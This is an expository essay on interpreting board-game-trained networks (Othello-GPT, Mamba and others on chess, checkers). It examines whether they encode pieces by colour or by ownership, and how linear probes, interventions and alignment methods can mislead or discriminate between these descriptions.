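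### Recurrent networks on chess and Othello

Most research on networks trained on board games uses transformers. For example, *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) trained seven kinds of transformer language model on Othello. The main evidence on recurrent networks comes from Mamba (a newer recurrent design meant to compete with transformers) and related models.

*Exploring Mamba's Capabilities with Chess*, a project inspired by Karvonen's work, trained a Mamba network and a transformer, each with about 50 million parameters, on the same Lichess games with the same settings. Mamba did slightly better against a weak version of the engine Leela Chess Zero, winning 74.9% of the time compared with 71.2% for the transformer. When games started with 20 random moves, Mamba won 45.6% of the time and the transformer 42.4%.

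The project then trained linear probes for three quantities: the engine's evaluation of the position, how much Mamba's latest move changed that evaluation, and the balance of material, which counts one point for a pawn, three for a knight or bishop, and so on. The probe for material was very accurate. The project takes this as evidence that Mamba tracks the pieces' positions, but a material count doesn't depend on where the pieces stand. None of the probes was trained to predict the contents of individual squares, so they can't show whether Mamba labels pieces by colour or by owner.

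The material balance could have given some evidence of whether the model uses colour or ownership. White's total minus Black's equals "mine minus theirs" on White's turns and has the opposite sign on Black's, just as the relation between colour and ownership reverses with the turn. Comparing the two labels over both players' turns would show which one a linear probe predicts better.

Walker and Lyons (2026), in *CHESS-WORLD-MODEL*, compared three recent recurrent designs, including the newest version of Mamba, with a transformer. They trained the networks on 10 million Lichess games to output the complete position after every move. Each position has 75 labels, of which 64 cover the squares, with pieces labelled white or black, and the rest cover whose turn it is, castling rights and a few other facts. A prediction counts as correct only if all 75 labels are right.

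With about 3 or 8 million parameters, the recurrent networks did much better than the transformer. At around 18 million, all four designs were nearly perfect on human games, but random legal games of the same length still separated them:

| Approximate size | Human games | Random games of the same length |
|---|---|---|
| 18 million parameters | 99.85 to 99.94% | 92.5 to 98.1% |
| 40 million parameters | 99.95 to 99.99% | 96.6 to 99.0% |

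The best network got about 80% of positions right on random games of natural length, which are longer than human games. A network can therefore score highly on human games and still make errors when it updates its board.

These results show that recurrent networks can track a chess board very well, but they don't show which variables the networks use internally. The networks were trained to produce white and black labels, so their success doesn't reveal what they would have learned from moves alone. A network could store the board relative to the player to move and convert it to colours at the last step.

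Othello would be a better place to compare the two, and programmers have also trained Mamba on it. One reason to expect a recurrent network to differ from Othello-GPT is that the recurrent network carries one state forward, while Othello-GPT never has to relabel an old board. If the recurrent network stored discs as "mine" and "theirs", it would have to reverse the label of every disc that the latest move did not flip, whereas black and white labels would change only for captured discs.

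How hard it is to relabel the board depends on the network's design. Walker and Lyons tested two versions of a recurrent network. In one, the matrix that updates the state can have negative eigenvalues, so part of the state can reverse its sign at each step. If a network stored "mine" as a positive number and "theirs" as a negative one, a single reversal would relabel the whole board. The version with only positive eigenvalues can't do this directly. Training both versions on lists of Othello moves, and probing each for colour and for ownership, would test whether the difficulty of relabelling affects which of the two a network learns.

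## What the cases show about assuming the game's variables

Comparing a probe for colour with a probe for ownership can only show which variable a network uses if the probes are limited in what they can compute. Without such a limit, the two probes always perform equally well.

### Two descriptions with the same information

If $c$ is a disc's colour, $t$ is the turn and $m = c \times t$ is ownership, then colour and turn together give the same information as ownership and turn.

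Let $x$ be the network's activations and $H(c \mid x)$ the uncertainty about the colour that remains once we have them. If the activations determine whose turn it is, then

$$H(c \mid x) = H(c \mid x, t) = H(m \mid x, t) = H(m \mid x).$$

The outer steps hold because $x$ already determines $t$. The middle step holds because colour and ownership determine each other once $t$ is known. An ideal decoder would therefore do exactly as well on black and white as on mine and theirs. Othello-GPT's activations encode the turn, at least until a player passes.

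An ideal decoder would produce this tie even on an untrained network, scoring 100% on both colour and ownership. Sutter and colleagues show that a transformer with random weights almost surely gives different activations for different inputs, if we ignore rounding. The activations would therefore determine the list of moves, which determines the board in both descriptions.

The same problem comes up when researchers ask which algorithm a network carries out. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give a small example. A circuit receives four bits, checks whether the first two match and whether the last two match, and then checks whether those two answers match. If we write every value as $+1$ or $-1$, with $+1$ for a match, checking for a match is multiplication:

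$$b_1 = a_1 a_2, \qquad b_2 = a_3 a_4, \qquad \text{output} = b_1 b_2.$$

A second circuit gives the same output from different internal variables:

$$d_1 = a_1 a_2, \qquad d_2 = a_1 a_2 a_3 a_4, \qquad \text{output} = d_2.$$

Here $b_1 = d_1$ and $b_2 = d_1 d_2$, which has the same form as $m = t \times c$.

Reversing $b_1$ reverses the first circuit's output, but reversing $d_1$ in the second circuit leaves the output unchanged, because that output depends only on $d_2$. To imitate the reversal of $b_1$ in the second circuit, a researcher would have to change $d_1$ and also replace the rule that computes $d_2$.

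This suggests a test for Othello in which a researcher waits until the network has computed the board, then changes only the network's record of whose turn it is. If later layers use colour and turn, the predictions should switch to the other player's moves. If they use ownership, the predictions should hardly change, because the relative board is enough to determine the legal moves. Baldwin's edit to the turn did change the predictions, but he made it after the first layer, when it could still affect how the network computed the board.

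The tie returns if we let any combination of changes count as a single edit. If a program that tracks ownership matches the network under every intervention, a program that tracks colour also matches it once we translate each edit. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that this kind of agreement doesn't show where the network represents each variable. Geiger and colleagues conclude that whether a system implements an algorithm depends on which translations we accept. If we accept only linear ones, the tie breaks, because no linear map converts ownership and whose turn it is into colour.

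### Evidence that can separate the variables

It is natural to restrict probes to linear ones, because a single neuron in the next layer can use anything a linear probe can decode. On Othello-GPT, linear probes decode whether a disc belongs to the player to move more accurately than whether it is black or white.

That comparison was decisive only because one of the probes failed. A network could also have separate directions for $c$, $m$ and $t$, which would put the four combinations of disc and player at the corners of a tetrahedron. A linear probe could then read all three variables, so we couldn't tell from probe scores which of them later layers use. Some chess networks may have such separate directions, since probes for white and black pieces worked well on them and the studies did not test ownership.

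A good probe score also doesn't show that the network uses the variable. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (Wu, 2026) distinguishes three claims that each need their own evidence: that a location can be recovered from a model's activations, that the model uses it to tell locations apart, and that the model infers routes from it. Othello-GPT uses ownership to find legal moves, but this doesn't show that it could count the black discs, even though its activations contain the information needed to count them.

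Edits are better evidence of use, but they can also mislead. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes how an edit can connect two directions that are unrelated in the network's own computation. In a small version of the paper's example, a language model's state contains two numbers. The first records whether the subject of a sentence is a man ($-3$) or a woman ($+3$), and nothing later in the model uses it. The second controls the verb, which is singular below zero and plural above. Both "the man" and "the woman" are singular, so their states are $(-3, -1)$ and $(3, -1)$.

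A researcher now takes the diagonal direction $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ and copies the component along it from the woman's state into the man's:

$$(-3, -1) + (3, 3) = (0, 2).$$

The second number is now positive, so the verb becomes plural. The edit makes the subject's gender appear to control whether the verb is singular or plural, but it doesn't in English or in the model.

The paper found such directions in real language models. In one experiment, the researchers looked for a variable that records whether to carry a one in two-digit addition. In Llama 3.1 8B, a small linear map found two dimensions through which they could change the answer by ten, as if they had switched the carry on or off. But when they deleted those dimensions, the model still got 98.8% of sums right, compared with 99.1% before. Almost half of all pairs of final digits require a carry, so a model that depended on these dimensions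 should have done far worse. (The paper notes that language models can sometimes compensate for deletions, so this is strong evidence but not proof.)

This problem is less serious for the Othello edits, because the researchers found the edit directions by training a probe only to read ownership, not to change the moves. In the example above, a probe for gender would put its weight on the first number, and an edit along that direction would do nothing. *Parasite Features* suggests that a probe's direction could still affect an unrelated output by coincidence, but this is very unlikely to happen on square after square and produce the right legal moves each time.

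A more direct test is to look at what later components read. Nanda's neuron for the move a3 responds to "theirs" on b4 and "mine" on c5, and the same weights work for both players. That neuron therefore uses the relative variable, but this is little evidence about the thousands of others. The decision trees that described many of Othello-GPT's neurons were given only relative labels. Giving the trees absolute labels (black and white) as well, and counting how often they split on each kind, would extend the comparison to the whole network.

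New contexts help distinguish candidate variables only if the variables differ in those contexts. For example, colour and ownership differ when we compare both players' turns, and turn and move count differ after a pass.

The network's mistakes can also help show which variables it stores. Millière and Buckner, like Geiger and colleagues, require that a representation can be wrong. Suppose Othello-GPT gets the turn wrong after a pass. If it stores colours, a colour probe should still read the board correctly, and only the turn should be wrong. If it stores ownership relative to the player it represents as next to move, "mine" and "theirs" should be swapped across the whole board. However, Othello-GPT makes few mistakes, so collecting enough of them would take many games.

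### Distance or squared distance

Nanda and colleagues describe the original choice of black and white labels as "projecting our preconceptions" onto the network. They illustrate the problem with gravity. By Newton's law, the force between two masses is

$$F = \frac{G m_1 m_2}{r^2},$$

where $r$ is the distance between them. Suppose that a network that computes this force has a neuron whose value is $r^2$. We could call this a nonlinear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance. They conclude that what counts as a natural feature may be in the eye of the beholder. (The example came from Martin Wattenberg.)

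The gravity example differs from Othello in one important way. If distances are spread evenly between zero and some maximum, a linear probe for distance on this neuron would explain about 94% of the variation:

$$\frac{\text{Cov}(r, r^2)^2}{\text{Var}(r)\,\text{Var}(r^2)} = \frac{(1/12)^2}{(1/12)(4/45)} = \frac{15}{16}.$$

The network represents the square of distance linearly, but a researcher might easily conclude that it represents distance itself, because distance always rises with its square and works nearly as well as a label. In Othello, labelling discs by colour instead of ownership fails badly enough for someone to notice, because the relation between the two reverses on every turn. Many mistaken labels may score well enough to go unnoticed.

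The choice is also less subjective than the phrase "eye of the beholder" suggests. A researcher has to add 3 to the neuron's value to change the distance from 1 to 2, and 5 to change it from 2 to 3. The edit needed to increase the distance by 1 therefore depends on the starting point, while the edit needed to increase the squared distance by 1 is always the same. If the next step divides by the neuron's value to get the force, then squared distance is also the variable that the network uses. But if another part of the network took the square root to work out a travel time, each description would be right for a different part.

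### A change of frame

Ownership is a familiar idea. Othello players think in terms of their own discs, and chess programmers orient the board to the player to move before passing it to an engine. A single multiplication converts colour to ownership. On this reading, the Othello case shows that a network adopted a convenient frame of reference, not that it uses concepts people would find alien.

This seems right as a description of the board. Nanda and colleagues also call the relative labels perfectly sensible in hindsight, so the two sides differ mainly in emphasis about Othello-GPT. Yet even this small change of frame made linear probes fail and led careful researchers to conclude that the representation was essentially nonlinear. They missed a simple label that they could have computed exactly at every move. In a domain without known rules, a missed label could be much harder to find.

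There are better candidates for unfamiliar variables inside the model's computation. For example, after a move on e1, neuron 421 pushes the model's representation of discs in the e column towards "theirs", even in some games where those discs are not theirs. We can say that the neuron detects captures along this line and is sometimes wrong, or that it accurately detects a different variable that has no name in Othello.

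Geiger and colleagues discuss this choice in general terms. For any network that makes mistakes, we can write a more complicated algorithm that reproduces its behavior, including the mistakes, and by their definition the network implements that algorithm. To call anything a mistake, we have to prefer a simpler algorithm that fits the network slightly less well. This preference comes from the researcher, though it may be reasonable if it leads to better predictions.

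### Whether relabelling can rescue any linear claim

The linear representation hypothesis can seem unfalsifiable if researchers may change the labels whenever a linear probe fails. For any direction in activation space, we can define a variable that is "yes" on one side and "no" on the other, and a linear probe will read it perfectly. The claim that a network represents something linearly is therefore empty unless the choice of labels is restricted.

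Relabelling is much harder if each label has to be a simple function of the game. A researcher who lists ten yes-or-no facts about the context, such as whose turn it is, and multiplies colour by every possible combination of them gets $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ sets of labels. On 1,000 new discs, labels unrelated to the activations would score within a few points of 50%, so none of the 1,024 sets would reach 99% by luck.

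Edits based on the relative labels also worked on both players' turns, which would not be expected if the relabelling were merely convenient. Relabelling can fail, too. On the smallest recurrent networks, neither labels for single positions nor labels for neighbouring pairs worked.

A determined defender of linearity could still find a label there. In the toy onion with scales of 1, 0.1 and 0.01, the first number in the state is

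$$1 \cdot [\text{a is first}] + 0.1 \cdot [\text{a is second}] + 0.01 \cdot [\text{a is third}],$$

where each bracket is 1 if the statement is true and 0 otherwise. If we call this sum a variable, the network represents it linearly. But that only redescribes the code. The network has to output one symbol at a time, and the sum isn't something the task asks for at any step.

Researchers can therefore test the hypothesis only if they choose the variable by some standard other than the probe's success. Garg recommends stating the target and the baseline before looking at any probe scores. When researchers relabel variables, it would also help to report how many sets of labels they tried and to test the final set on new games.

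### Maps that fit any algorithm

The opposite approach keeps the expected variable and allows a more flexible map between it and the activations. This has a serious problem, which Sutter and colleagues call the non-linear representation dilemma.

In one method, the researcher trains a reversible map from a network's activations to a new set of numbers, some of which are supposed to hold the variables of an algorithm. The researcher then swaps those numbers between two inputs, maps the result back into the network, and checks whether the output changes as it would in the algorithm.

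For colour in Othello, the map could be as simple as

$$(m, t) \mapsto (m \times t,\ t).$$

Applying the map twice gives back the original pair, because $t^2 = 1$. The first number after the map is the colour. If a researcher changes it and maps back, the ownership changes too and the right moves become legal. The test would therefore seem to show that a network stores colour even if it stores only ownership and turn, so researchers can't use a nonlinear map to determine whether a network stores colour or ownership.

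The theorem that unrestricted maps can match any algorithm for a task to any network that solves it rests mainly on two assumptions: different inputs always produce different activations, and every layer could produce any output, given suitable activations. In experiments, flexible maps could also match algorithms to networks that had not learned the task. In one task, the model had to complete a sentence about one person giving something to another by naming the recipient. Language models with 31 and 70 million parameters couldn't do this, but flexible maps could still align them with an algorithm for it.

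The proof shows only that a suitable map exists. A researcher still has to find it from limited data, and it may not work on new inputs. In the study, a map learned on one set of names did poorly on new names. This is a good reason to test any map on new contexts, but such tests don't fully solve the problem, because other maps did generalise to new examples.

The 410-million-parameter model began to do the naming task after about 3,000 training steps. The most flexible map fitted the model almost perfectly at every stage, even before training, but a linear map fitted well only as the model learned the task. The researchers say this inclines them towards the linear description, though they can't formally justify the inclination.

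They advise restricting the map to linear functions when there is independent reason to think that a feature is linear, and otherwise weighing the map's accuracy against its complexity. There is such a reason for Othello-GPT, because its neurons read the residual stream through weighted sums. The onion edit is a compromise between accuracy and complexity, since it has a fixed form and few free parameters.

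A linear map isn't a guarantee either, as the carry-one example showed. *Parasite Features* proves that invertible linear maps can produce the illusion whenever the two groups of inputs are far enough apart relative to the spread within each group. It proves a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions.

### Comparing networks with each other

In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yifei Yuan and Anders Søgaard doubt that probes are the right tool. They argue that probes can pick up spurious correlations and don't show how information is arranged across the whole network, so they miss relations such as which squares are close together.

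Their alternative compares networks directly. They trained seven kinds of language model on Othello moves, recorded the activations of two of them on the same games, and looked for a linear map from one set to the other. In the supervised version, they fitted the map to activations matched across 1,000 games. The unsupervised version inferred the correspondence without any matched examples. They then measured the cosine similarity of the aligned activations.

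The similarities were fairly high, ranging from 69% to 97% across models and games. GPT-2 and Bart had a similarity of 93% on random games in the supervised version. The paper presents this as stronger evidence than the earlier probe results that the models learn the Othello board.

But the networks in this comparison had each trained on only 20,000 games. On random games, the most probable move was illegal about 27% of the time for that GPT-2 and about 32% for that Bart. Networks that predict illegal moves this often probably don't share an accurate representation of the board. Because they receive the same input, their activations could also align well if they recorded only the recent moves and their place in the list. Aligning untrained networks in the same way would show how much of the similarity comes from the input alone.

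In the two best models, the square whose representation was most similar to that of the predicted move was next to it on the board. This addresses the concern about spatial relations, although weights from earlier linear probes had shown some of the same geometry.

The method could help with the choice between colour and ownership when two networks differ. If one network stored colour and turn, and another stored ownership and turn, no linear map could fully align them, because ownership is the product of colour and turn. Poor alignment between two accurate networks would therefore suggest that they use different variables. Good alignment would suggest that they share a code, but researchers would still have to name a variable and test it to find out what that code is.

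### A check for a new network

CheckersGPT's 88% score with relative labels does not settle how a transformer trained on lists of checkers moves stores the pieces.

The researcher should first list the facts about the context that could change how the network stores a piece, including whose turn it is, the place in the move list, the kind of token at which the probe reads the activations, and whether a player is partway through a multiple capture. In checkers, a player with no legal move loses instead of passing, so the move count determines whose turn it is.

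The researcher should write down the candidate sets of labels before training any probes. One set is black and white, and another is mine and theirs. Ordinary checkers pieces move in opposite directions for the two players, so a third set is mine and theirs with the board turned 180 degrees for one player. With the usual numbering from 1 to 32, this turn changes square $n$ to square $33 - n$.

Next, for each set of labels, the researcher trains one linear probe on Black's turns, one on White's turns, and one on both together, using the same number of examples for each. The researcher also trains a nonlinear probe on both together, with an untrained network as a control.

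The researcher can then compare the two probes, as in the test proposed for chess. If the direction for a black piece on square 11 on Black's turns matches the direction for a white piece on square 22 on White's turns, the network stores ownership on a rotated board.

A researcher can compute a floor by training a predictor on a simplified board that moves the pieces but never removes captured ones. If a probe scored 88%, it would have recovered only a fifth of the accuracy between the floor and 100% with a floor of 85%, but 70% of it with a floor of 60%. Garg suggests using several floors, each with more information than the last, when no single choice is obvious. Each set of labels needs its own floor, computed with the same type of predictor as the probe.

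The last step is to edit the activations with one fixed vector that turns an opponent's piece into one's own on both players' turns. The researcher should try several layers and use a random vector of the same length as a control. Deleting the probe's directions and counting the legal moves that remain helps rule out the kind of illusion in the carry-one example.

These results would point to a different variable or to a different code:

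| Step | Different variable | Different code |
|---|---|---|
| List the contexts | The rules become simpler under new labels | The network has little room for everything it must store |
| Train separate and joint probes | Separate probes work but the joint one fails | All linear probes fail but a nonlinear one works |
| Compare directions | They are opposite, or match those of another square | They are unrelated, or one direction serves several items |
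| Compute floors | New labels score far above their floor, the old ones don't | Only nonlinear probes score far above the floor |
| Edit | One vector works in every context under the new labels | The edit works only if its size depends on an item's place in a sequence |

If separate probes for the two players' turns find unrelated directions, the network may have a separate code for each player. A joint probe might still work, since a single linear probe can sometimes combine two codes that occupy different directions. Edits would distinguish separate codes from a shared one, because with separate codes, a vector from one player's turns would have little effect on the other player's turns.

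Results are hardest to interpret when every linear probe fails and a nonlinear one works. The model may use a different code, or the researcher may have left an important fact off the list of contexts. Othello-GPT produced this result before researchers accounted for whose turn it was.

The nonlinear probe may also help the researcher find the missing fact. For each position, the researcher can compute the gradient of the probe's output, which is the direction in which changing the activations would change the output fastest. If the probe computes colour as $m \times t$, the gradient can take only four values, so the gradients should fall into four clusters. Sorting the positions by cluster would reveal that Black is to move in two of the clusters and White in the other two, even if the researcher had never considered the turn.

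In an onion representation, linear probes should decode the first item well and each later item less well, and the edit needed to replace an item should get steadily smaller for later items. The gradients should not form a small set of clusters that match a fact about the context.
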